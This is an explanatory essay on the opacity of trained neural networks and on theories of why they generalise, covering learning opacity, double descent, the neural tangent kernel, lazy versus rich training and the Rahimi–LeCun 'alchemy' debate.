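In 1976 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon denied that computer programs were black boxes, because people had designed both the machines and the programs, so "we can open them up and look inside" (quoted in Sudmann, *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence*). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this is no longer true of AI. Engineers understand the process that produces a modern AI system, but they didn't choose the billions of numbers that result. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that such systems are grown, and take this as a reason to doubt that an AI will want what its developers intended.

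The designer of a bridge knows what each beam is for because they put it there for a reason. Karpathy wrote microgpt, but nobody chose the value of its 700th weight, so writing the program doesn't tell him what that weight is for. Anything known about the finished network must come from studying it after training, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did with NETtalk.

People can understand some grown systems. Training produced the final weights of our two-weight network, and we understand it completely. Decision-tree programs also learn their rules from data, and a short list of such rules is easy to read. Biologists know a good deal about tomato plants, though no gardener designed them.

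Designing a system also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it. Creel gives the example of climate models. Over the years, programmers join separate models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and add patches that have no basis in theory but get the combined model to run. These patches can change what the model does in ways that nobody can trace. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, acknowledged this possibility long before their book. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* says that a system may be open to inspection and yet so complex that it is no better than a black box in practice.

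So growing a system removes one source of knowledge about it, the designer's reasons. How much people can learn about it in other ways remains an open question. For safety, the loss matters most in situations that developers have tested little. An engineer can expect a well-designed bridge to bear a load that nobody has tried, because the engineer can work out from the design why it should. Developers of a grown system have less basis for predicting its behavior outside the cases they tested. That is a good reason for caution, but showing that the system has harmful goals requires further arguments.

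Some researchers have used the word "grow" to make nearly the opposite point. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, who simulate societies, suggested in 1996 that people might one day take "Can you explain it?" to mean "Can you grow it?" Beisbart's 2025 article *Digging deeper with deep learning?* rejects this for neural networks, because explaining something is a different achievement from reproducing it. Epstein and Axtell have a point when the rules of a simulation are simple and the question is whether they are enough to produce a pattern. In that sense, Anthropic's training of Claude shows that predicting text is enough to produce a system that adds, but it took a separate study to find out how Claude does it.

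### Is the obstacle complexity or opacity?

In 2026 two groups of researchers described training in similar ways but drew what look like opposite conclusions. Simon and colleagues noted that people in many sciences have to infer a system's equations from observations, whereas in deep learning they write the equations themselves. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", they wrote, so the central challenge is complexity rather than opacity. The architecture, data, loss and update rule interact in nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional ways. They still expect averages and other coarse quantities to show regularities, which their programme, learning mechanics, aims to find.

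Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, agree that researchers have full access, but they think training is still opaque. They define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training and of the resulting phenomena, such as how fast the loss falls or which of its many low points training reaches. If researchers can see everything and still find these phenomena surprising, they must lack something other than access. Stein and Raidl trace the opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

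One is sensitivity to initial conditions. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with the logistic map, a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next:

xₙ₊₁ = r · xₙ · (1 − xₙ)

With r = 4, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.530 in the tenth generation, and a starting value of 0.52 gives about 0.996. The rule is short and contains no randomness, but an initial difference of 0.01 has grown to almost half the possible range.

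Stein and Raidl think a network's exact starting weights matter less than the method used to draw them. They cite 2010 work by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, who compared methods that drew weights evenly from different ranges. Test error differed by as much as 12% for networks whose units used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function. Stein and Raidl compare this with the annual ImageNet contest in image recognition, where the winning error rate fell by 13.7 percentage points between 2012 and 2017. A 2015 study by Kaiming He and colleagues found a task on which a network learned with one method but not with another, though both drew weights from bell curves that differed in only one setting.

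This shows that the recipe can matter a great deal, but 12% is the largest gap for one kind of unit, and the comparison with ImageNet is loose, since a point of error is much harder to remove on some tasks than on others. Calling a change of range "small" is also debatable, as Stein and Raidl acknowledge. More importantly, the example shows researchers coming to understand a sensitivity, because Glorot and Bengio could explain much of what they saw. An S-shaped function is nearly flat at both ends. When a unit's input falls there, the slope of the loss with respect to its weights is close to zero and gradient descent hardly changes them, so training is slow or fails if the recipe puts many units in the flat regions.

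Stein and Raidl say this sensitivity weakens pragmatic understanding, the ability to anticipate the typical results of a choice without calculating them, and so to control them. By their account, there are few principled guidelines for choosing a recipe, and people often guess. They do not claim that the sensitivity prevents researchers from describing the training process correctly. Someone training a network knows every starting weight, unlike a meteorologist, who can never measure the atmosphere exactly and whose small errors grow until the forecast is useless.

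The second property is feedback. Gradient descent changes each weight by an amount that depends on all the others, and the change then affects the next slope for all of them. In nature, such feedback often makes it impossible to find a formula for how each part will behave, and Stein and Raidl suggest that it may do the same in networks. Without a formula, researchers have to rely on experiments and statistics. Critics of such work in machine learning complain that researchers design experiments to favour their own methods, concentrate on performance, leave key concepts vague and put too much trust in statistical tests. Some published results have failed to replicate. These problems are evidence of poor understanding, but much of the trouble comes from bad research habits, which researchers could fix without changing the feedback.

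Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues reported training a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. How well it did on new images depended on whether it had first been trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and for how long. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang reversed a trained network's answers on 16 of 30 test images by changing a single training image so slightly that people could not see the difference. Stein and Raidl conclude that looking at training data may not reveal important effects. But Koh and Liang found the right change by calculation, using an estimate of how a training image affects later answers, so the effect was to some extent predictable.

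Stein and Raidl argue that all three properties are essential to how networks learn. A network that didn't respond to its data, for instance, couldn't learn from it. They conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, and that trying to reduce opacity might be "a pipe dream" unless people build interpretable learning methods from the outset.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the argument, which shows that we can't get rid of the properties, but not that we can't understand their effects. Our two-weight network has all three properties: its final weights depend on where they started, the slope for each weight depends on the other, and the training example determines their product. Yet for very small steps, a short formula gives the final weights exactly. The formula doesn't carry over to realistic networks because they are far bigger and also nonlinear. A coarser theory might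 work for them, but researchers will have to try to find out.

The two sides agree on nearly all the facts about training itself. Both say that researchers can record everything and that the parts interact in complicated ways, and Stein and Raidl also recommend looking for coarser descriptions. Much of the dispute is about the word "opacity". Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people may use it either for a property of an AI system or for the situation of the people trying to know about it. Simon and colleagues mean that the system hides nothing, while Stein and Raidl mean that people don't understand it, and both claims are true of microgpt.

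Stein and Raidl obscure this by adding that learning opacity comes from the structure of machine learning and not from human cognitive limits. That fits poorly with pragmatic understanding, which is an ability people have or lack. If someone found a good rule of thumb for starting weights, practitioners could anticipate results that they can't now, even though the networks would be the same.

The one real disagreement is about how far understanding will get, and it can be tested. Simon and colleagues point to a mathematical scheme for scaling a network's settings with its width. With it, the best learning rate for a narrow transformer is also close to the best for a much wider one, so engineers can choose the rate without first training the large network. This is pragmatic understanding of one hyperparameter, although the theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks and does not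 fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. Stein and Raidl suggest testing whether an explanation of some training phenomenon still holds when the data or their order change, and they know of no study that has done this. If explanations usually hold, a general theory could explain more than their paper suggests. If most fail, researchers may have to rely on many local theories.

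### Understanding the world with an opaque network

Scientists often care less about a network than about what it can teach them about other things, such as disease or the weather. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argued that they usually don't have to understand the network first to learn about these things. On this view, they are limited by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing in the world it is supposed to represent.

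Sullivan's main comparison is with Schelling's model of segregation, in which counters move to be near their own kind. Scientists can run it on a checkerboard or in any programming language, and they don't need to follow each counter to learn from it. But to use the model to explain why a real city is segregated, they need evidence that people there also move to be near their own kind. For years they had none, and later studies supplied only limited evidence. That evidence made the model more informative about cities, which examining the code more closely would not have done.

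Sullivan then turned to Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai hospital in New York trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. In a test on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, it raised predictive accuracy by 15%. It did surprisingly well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. "We can build these models," said Joel Dudley, one of its makers, "but we don't know how they work." According to Sullivan, Deep Patient shows how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records but not why any patient develops it. Explaining why would take evidence that the patterns it uses reflect causes of the disease and not just correlates.

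In a reply, Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart argued that networks are not like Schelling's model, whose rule anyone can state in a sentence and use to reason about what the model will do. For a network that reads handwritten digits, there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people know the right answer only for the tiny fraction that someone has labelled. The rule the network has learned for the rest is too complicated for anyone to state or reason about in this way. Räz and Beisbart also thought that Deep Patient shows only that prediction is possible and doesn't show a possible cause of schizophrenia.

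Räz and Beisbart mainly argue that link uncertainty is hard to separate from ignorance about the network. In one well-known case, a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned to predict a lower risk of death for those with asthma. Hospitals had been treating these patients more intensively, so the correlation was real, but sending them home because of it could have killed them. To tell whether a network has picked up a cause or a misleading correlation, a doctor has to find out which features it uses, which requires understanding the network better. I think Räz and Beisbart are right. Sullivan's claim holds when the hidden details don't matter to the question, as with the order in which Schelling's counters move, but people often don't know which details of a trained network they can ignore.

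Eamon Duede (2023) objected to both sides' focus on what a network's output can justify. Scientists can also use a network to decide what to investigate, and then justify the result by other means. In Duede's best example, mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of a knot and its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, so some connection probably existed. They then measured how much each input affected the predictions and found three that mattered most. They used these to form a conjecture, found counterexamples to it, and proved a revised version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so its validity doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the network or on where the idea came from.

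This resolves the worry about opacity in mathematics, where a proof can replace the network. It helps much less when people need the prediction itself, as when a doctor is choosing a treatment. Duede accepted that opacity is a problem in such cases.

Beisbart's 2025 article covers the remaining case, in which scientists have only a network and its correct predictions. It gives conditions, compatible with most philosophical accounts, for understanding why something happened. The person needs an explanation that contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism and leaves out what is irrelevant. The explanation must be at least roughly correct, and the person must accept it for good reasons and be able to use it, for example to work out what would have happened if conditions had been slightly different.

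Beisbart applies this to a group of 32 networks that Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained to predict the weather across the globe. The networks' forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, though the researchers had put in almost no knowledge of meteorology. We can write such a forecast as an argument: the weather now has certain features; the later weather depends on the present weather in the way the network calculates; therefore the later weather will have certain other features. In a conventional forecast, the middle step is given by the equations of fluid motion, which meteorologists know as laws of nature. The network's middle step might contain a law too, but its users cannot tell, so they have no explanation that they could accept or use, however accurate the forecast is.

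Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the movements of the planets and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built Newton's second and third laws into it. Beisbart sums this up as "explanation in, explanation out". Training also recovered the unknown masses, so this was a real discovery within that framework, but the researchers could recognise the law because they already knew what kind of explanation to look for.

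A model with no such laws built in can still help if people experiment on it. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger described a model made of many decision trees, trained on past temperatures and on changes in the energy reaching and leaving the atmosphere. The model reproduced the observed warming when run with the human contribution to those changes, but not when run without it. If the model represents the climate accurately, this is evidence that human activity caused at least part of the warming. Scientists get this explanation by comparing the two runs, and they can state it briefly without describing any of the trees.

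## Why trained networks generalise, from 2016

A weather network is useful only if it gives good forecasts for days outside its training data. Long before deep learning, statisticians had a theory of when models would generalise in this way, and its advice about small models was sensible. In 2016 an experiment on image classifiers showed that the theory could not explain why large networks generalise. Researchers have since proposed several other explanations.

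### The classical guarantee

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the theory with the example of someone who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness. This person tastes a sample and picks a rule that fits it. The rule's training error is the share of the sample it gets wrong, and its test error is the probability that it gets a new mango wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. The theory assumes that all the mangoes, sampled and new, come independently from the same source.

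If the taster had picked the rule beforehand, the sample would be a fair test of it, much like an opinion poll. But people pick the rule after tasting, and with enough rules to choose from, some will fit the sample by luck. A useful guarantee therefore has to cover every available rule at once. If there are M rules and n mangoes in the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

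test error ≤ training error + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With 1,000 mangoes, 1,000 rules and δ at 5%, the last term is 0.07, so the test error is at most 7 percentage points above the training error. With a million rules, this limit rises to about 9 points. The guarantee weakens slowly as the number of rules grows.

Most sets of rules are infinite, such as all the straight lines that could separate good mangoes from bad on a chart of colour against softness. For these, the VC dimension replaces ln M. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way, which is three for straight lines on a flat chart. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a guarantee for every possible source of data exists exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension can differ from the number of adjustable parameters, and Sterkenburg and colleagues mention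 a family of sine curves with one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. In neural networks, however, it tends to grow with the number of weights.

This theory supported the familiar advice to choose a model that is neither too limited nor too rich. A set of rules that is too limited contains no good rule, and one that is too rich lets the learner fit chance patterns in the sample, so test error should first fall and then rise as models get richer. People who wanted to use a rich model were supposed to add regularisation, a penalty that trades some fit for simplicity.

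### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They then trained the same networks on the same 50,000 photographs after replacing every label with a random one. The labels now had nothing to do with the pictures, so no network could do better than about 10% on new photographs. The researchers expected training to fail or slow down a great deal. They kept all the hyperparameters as they were, and these are the accuracies they found without regularisation:

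| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. Fitting the random labels took only a few times longer than fitting the true ones. The networks could also fit random labels on images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily with the share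 they changed. The networks were evidently memorising the random labels while still learning from the true ones.

A classical bound depends on the set of functions and the number of examples, and it holds whatever the source of the labels. It therefore has to hold for random labels, where Inception's gap is about 90 points. The bound is the same for the true labels, so it can't be much below 90 points there either, although the actual gap is only 14. The formula for M rules gives an even looser bound. If each of Inception's weights takes up 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible settings, and the last term comes to about 19, or 1,900 percentage points, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100 points anyway.

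Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a more refined measure, Rademacher complexity. It applies to functions h that answer +1 or −1, and it takes random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1:

R = average over random labels of [ the largest value, over all h, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

R is 1 if the set of functions can match any set of labels. For two-class problems, the bound adds roughly R to the training error, so when R is near 1 the bound allows a test error of 100%.

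The same training procedure found functions that fit random labels, so the set of functions gradient descent can reach is also rich, even if it is only a small part of what the architecture can express. Counting only that set therefore doesn't solve the theory's problem. Regularisation doesn't solve it either. Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with a penalty on large weights and random cropping of the images, and 85.75% with neither, so the two techniques help, but most of the generalisation was there without them.

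A proof that training reaches zero loss may reveal nothing about generalisation, because training also reaches zero loss on random labels, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. Networks do seem to learn something about the images even when the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels first can help a network learn from fresh images afterwards, but it can also hurt because the later layers become too specialised.

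The classical theorems are still true. They guarantee good generalisation for any source of data if a certain condition is met, and large networks don't meet it. The networks might still do well on the data people actually use. That leaves the question of why training produces a function that also works on new data, when so many functions fit the training data perfectly.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, studied what happens when a model keeps growing after it can fit all its training data. They trained a two-layer network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, keeping the first layer random so that training adjusted only the weights on a chosen number of random features. As they added features, test error fell and then rose, as classical theory predicts. It peaked at 10,000 features,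 one for each image, where the model first fitted the training data exactly and was useless for classifying new digits. With more features, the error fell again and ended below its earlier minimum. They called this curve double descent.

They found a similar curve when they trained both layers on 4,000 digits. The network has to produce ten output numbers for each image, so the peak came at about 40,000 weights, which is a hidden layer of only about 50 units.

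A small example shows how extra features can help. Suppose a linear model has two weights and two training examples, one with features (1, 1) and target 1, and the other with features (1, 1.1) and target 1.5. Only the weights −4 and 5 fit both examples exactly. These large weights nearly cancel on the training data, but they exaggerate small differences between new inputs. If we add a third feature that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, infinitely many solutions fit, and the one with the smallest sum of squared weights is about 0.48, 0.52 and 0.45. Adding a feature can't make the smallest solution larger, because the new feature's weight could be zero.

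Belkin and colleagues think this is what happens past the peak. In one example, a curve through ten points had weights of overall size 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, after an adjustment for the number of features. The second curve was visibly smoother. In the experiments with random features, they chose the solution with the smallest weights themselves whenever several fitted the data. Gradient descent also finds this solution for linear models if the weights start at zero, because every update is then a combination of the training inputs. For networks in which all the layers learn, they only conjecture that training favours small weights.

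Many networks may also be too small for the second descent. By the same calculation, examples times outputs, a network would need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet exactly, more than many ImageNet models had. Belkin and colleagues suggest that the classical curve is the better guide in such cases.

### The neural tangent kernel

Another way to find out which function training picks is to simplify the network until its training can be solved exactly. One can replace the network by a straight-line approximation around its starting weights:

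f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ (slope of f₀(x) for each weight) × (change in that weight)

Here f₀ is the network before training. The approximation is linear in the weights, but it can still be a complicated function of the input x. It implies that a small step of gradient descent on a training example x′ changes the output for any other input x by

learning rate × K(x, x′) × (target − output for x′)

where K(x, x′) multiplies the slope at x by the slope at x′ for each weight and adds up the results. K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a correction to one input carries over to another. If K is large for two pictures of frogs, a network that learns the label of one will also move towards the right answer on the other.

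Normally K changes as the weights do. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that it settles down as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. In that limit K no longer depends on the random draw of starting weights, and it stays the same throughout training. With squared error, the solution is then simple. The network's error splits into separate patterns across the training inputs, each with its own number λ, and after time t the amount left of each pattern is

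initial amount × e^(−λt)

At t = 1, a pattern with λ = 2 has shrunk to 14% of its initial size, while one with λ = 0.1 is still at 90%. Jacot and colleagues take this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow patterns.

This was a big advance because it shows that sufficiently wide networks can reach zero loss despite a complicated loss surface, and it identifies the function they end up with. Because K depends on the architecture, it also links the choice of architecture to the kind of function the network tends to learn. Simon and colleagues describe later work that uses K and the structure of the data to predict test error accurately, and they note that linearised models also show double descent.

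### Lazy and rich training

The drawback of this solution is that the hidden layers learn almost nothing, because each weight in an infinitely wide network moves so little that the activity of the hidden units barely changes. Real networks do change their hidden activity, and this seems to matter a great deal. For example, to predict which way a face is turned, it helps to treat photographs of two people facing the same way as similar, even if almost every pixel differs. A network with a fixed K has to rely on the similarities it started with. Simon and colleagues say that linearised theories therefore often overestimate how much data a network needs.

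Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name lazy training to the case in which the straight-line approximation stays good until the end. They showed that it comes from the scale of the network's output and not from width as such. For squared error, training is lazy when

(distance from initial output to target) × (curvature of the network) / (its slope)²

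is much less than 1. Slope and curvature here describe how the output responds to the weights. If the output starts at zero and we multiply it by α, the distance stays the same while slope and curvature both grow by a factor of α, so the whole expression shrinks by α. In plainer terms, a network with a large multiplier can reach its targets with tiny movements of the weights. Even the two-weight network can be lazy: K for the training example doubles from 2 to 4 if both weights start at 1, but it only rises from 100.01 to 100.07 if they start at 10 and 0.1.

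Simon and colleagues repeated one of these experiments in 2026. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those three units. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Researchers now call the first kind of training rich. Infinitely wide networks can also be rich if their final-layer weights shrink faster as width increases.

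Lazy training is probably not why deep learning works so well. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks did worse on images as their training became lazier, and ended up no better than some older linear methods.

In one simple network, the effect of the starting scale on the final function is known exactly. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied

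f(x) = Σ βᵢxᵢ, where βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

Training adjusts u and v, which all start at the same value α. The output therefore starts at zero. They proved that if gradient descent with very small steps fits the data, it ends at the solution with the smallest value of

Q = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

For large α, this amounts to minimising the sum of the squares of the β's. For very small α, it amounts to minimising the sum of their absolute values, which favours solutions where most of the β's are zero.

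Take a single training example with inputs 1 and 2 and target 2. Any β₁ and β₂ with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 will fit. The formula gives these results:

| Starting value α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 |

The preference for using few inputs comes from the way the network multiplies its weights together and from starting with small weights, not from a term in the loss. Where only r of d inputs matter, Woodworth and colleagues show that about r × ln d examples are enough when the initial weights are very small, up to a constant factor, whereas lazy training needs a number proportional to d. With 5 relevant inputs out of 1,000, that is roughly 35 examples against 1,000. They also found that the initial weights may have to be exponentially small to get close to the limit, which would make it hard to reach in experiments.

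### Strong patterns before weak ones

Rich training can also be solved exactly in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found that these networks learn the strong patterns in their data before the weak ones.

Suppose a network with one hidden layer learns ten properties of two animals, a canary and a salmon. Each animal has its own input unit. Eight properties are 1 for both, and the other two are 1 for the canary and −1 for the salmon. The data then contains two patterns, or modes, one for what the animals share and one for how they differ. A mode's strength s is its singular value in the table of animals and properties, which is √(2 × 8) = 4 for the shared mode and √(2 × 2) = 2 for the difference mode.

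Let u be how much of a mode the network has learned so far. If the two layers start out equally small and lined up with the modes, each mode develops separately, according to

τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate and t counts passes through the data. Growth is slow at first because u is tiny, then fast, and then slow again as u approaches s. The time it takes to learn half of a mode is

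t = (τ/2s) · ln( (s − u₀)/u₀ )

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a starting value u₀ of 0.001, the network learns half of the shared mode after about 1,040 passes and half of the difference after 1,900. After 1,400 passes it has learned 95% of the shared mode and 12% of the difference. Its outputs are then about 0.95 for both animals on the shared properties, but only 0.12 for the canary and −0.12 for the salmon on the other two, so they barely distinguish the two animals. By 3,000 passes the network has learned 99% of the difference.

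The delay depends on having two layers of weights. If there were only one, the equation would be τ · du/dt = s − u, and the network would learn 95% of both modes after the same 3,000 passes. With two layers, each layer's slope is proportional to the other layer's weights, so a mode grows faster once it has grown a little, and a strong mode is learned sooner than a weak one.

Saxe and colleagues assumed uncorrelated inputs and special initial weights, but simulations from small random weights stayed close to their formula. A nonlinear network that learned 1,000 features of 32 items also stayed close, though they warn that this result probably depends on the task. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes a follow-up from 2019 in which deep linear networks reproduced several findings about how infants acquire concepts, including that they learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Connectionists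 had earlier modelled concept acquisition with nonlinear networks.

If random errors in the data mostly add weak patterns, a network that learns strong patterns first will learn the signal before the noise. That would help explain generalisation when training stops early. It doesn't explain Zhang and colleagues' results, because their networks trained until they had fitted every label. In the canary example, the order of learning doesn't affect the final function.

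### Is there anything special about deep learning?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the puzzle was largely a misunderstanding. Physicists had described double descent by 1989. Much simpler models than neural networks can also fit noise and still generalise. One example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, trained with the penalty

Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1

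where wⱼ is the weight on xʲ. High powers cost more, so the polynomial uses them only when the data requires it. It can fit pure noise, but if the points lie on a line it gives a line. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias: the model can represent almost anything, but prefers some functions to others that fit equally well. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, likewise fitted CIFAR-10 with partly wrong labels perfectly, and its test accuracy declined only gradually as the share of wrong labels grew.

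Wilson also argues that a suitable theory of generalisation already existed. Before seeing the data, give every function h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

If M functions all get the weight 1/M, this is the classical bound again. With unequal weights, the bound is tighter for functions with a large weight, however many others the network could have represented. A natural choice is to give more weight to functions with a short description, such as a small compressed file.

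This bound passes the test that the classical ones failed. A function that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits, which pushes the bound above 100%. A network that makes no training errors and compresses to 4,000 bits would have a bound of about 17%. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a related method to prove, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Researchers have since obtained meaningful bounds for language models with billions of weights.

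There is now a theory that can certify that a trained network generalises, but it is less clear that the theory explains why. We can calculate the bound only after training, when we know how far the network compresses, and the formula doesn't explain why training found a compressible function. Wilson notes that larger networks often compress to smaller files, perhaps because simple solutions take up a larger share of their possible weights. In one study, researchers drew weights at random until the loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. This suggests that much of the preference for simple solutions comes from the architecture and not from gradient descent. But Wilson calls the cause of the stronger preference in larger models "a fascinating open question".

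Sterkenburg and colleagues object to using simplicity to explain generalisation at all. They accept that a classical theorem connects generalisation to the simplicity of a whole set of functions, but they know of no comparable theorem for single functions, whose simplicity depends on the language used to describe them. Wilson's bound is not such a theorem, because it holds for any weights P(h) chosen in advance, including weights that favour complicated functions. It gives a good result only if the functions that fit the data are ones we gave high weight. Those functions also have short descriptions, but that is a fact about the data and needs its own explanation.

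I think this is right, and the network studied by Woodworth and colleagues illustrates it. We know exactly how training gives that network a preference for using few inputs, but whether the preference helps depends on the problem. The small start is better if the true rule is β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1, but the large one is better if it is β₁ = 0.4 and β₂ = 0.8. Damien Teney and colleagues found in 2025 that standard networks' preference for simplicity suits images but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. In the same year, Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued that deep networks succeed on images because they are good at exploiting particular statistical regularities in real images. We would have to work out this kind of explanation separately for different sorts of data.

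### Puzzles and networks in use

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that researchers spend too much effort on curiosities. Its examples are double descent, grokking (generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data) and the lottery ticket hypothesis (that a large untrained network contains a small one that could do as well if trained alone). The papers that introduced these had over 7,000 citations together by June 2025, but practitioners rarely encounter the effects. Double descent tends to disappear with suitable regularisation, and it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

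To show that an explanation can fit the evidence and still be of little use, they rounded the weights of some networks to whole numbers and counted how many were prime. The count tracked test performance in one example of double descent and one of grokking. This "theory" accounts for both effects without using the test labels, but nobody could use it to predict anything else or to build a better network. They contrast such narrow hypotheses with broad theories, which make predictions about other settings that could turn out to be wrong. On this view, double descent is worth studying because it made people revise a general belief about what happens as models grow.

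One objection is that nobody knows in advance which research will prove useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar answer that researchers can still guess better than chance, as they do whenever they choose a project. Their complaint shouldn't count against artificial experiments in general. Training a network on random labels was worthwhile by Jeffares and van der Schaar's own standard, because although nobody needs such a network, the experiment ruled out a family of explanations of why useful networks generalise.

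The complaint applies more strongly to solvable models whose results hold only under their own assumptions. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the nonlinear models solved so far each describe one part of training, and that as of 2026 no common framework joins them. Some ideas seem to apply to systems in use. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that a language model changes almost linearly during fine-tuning, so the kernel theory may work better for this stage than for training from scratch, when the network still has to learn its features.

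## Mathematics for single design choices, from 2017

In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted a prize at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, for work he had done with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he told the audience, as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. Alchemists had found ways to make glass and dye cloth without knowing why their methods worked, and Rahimi thought people who trained neural networks were in a similar position.

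Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he pointed out that engineers have nearly always built things before anyone had a theory of them. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He argued that insisting on theory could even do harm. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods with provable guarantees, although the networks already worked well.

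Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than this suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and didn't ask for mathematics for its own sake. He thought newcomers needed simple experiments and simple theorems to learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they used "rigour" mainly to mean controlled experiments like those physicists run, rather than trying things until something beats a benchmark. LeCun also wanted better theory, as he later wrote for the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* workshop, but he doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks exist.

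*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) is a good example of what Rahimi was complaining about. In a transformer, a feed-forward layer follows each attention step. It multiplies its input by a set of weights, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies what is left by more weights. Shazeer tested gated layers, which compute two sets of sums from the same input and multiply them together, number by number. With the same number of weights and the same amount of computation, the best gated layer lowered the loss on new text from 1.677 to 1.633. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found a similar drop, from 1.865 to 1.807. Shazeer offered no explanation, writing, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Gated layers are now standard in large language models.

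### The size of the starting weights

A few lines of mathematics help a lot with some other design choices, such as how large to make a network's random starting weights.

A unit in a layer adds up n numbers, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights are random and as likely to be negative as positive, the terms partly cancel, and the sum grows with the square root of n:

size of the sum = √n × size of the weights × size of the inputs

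Here "size" means the square root of the average square. Suppose every layer has 1,000 units, and the inputs and weights both have size 1. The first layer's sums then have size √1,000, or about 32. Replacing negative sums with zero halves the average square, so each later layer multiplies the size by √500, or about 22. After ten more layers the sums are about 31 trillion times larger, and training cannot start with numbers that large.

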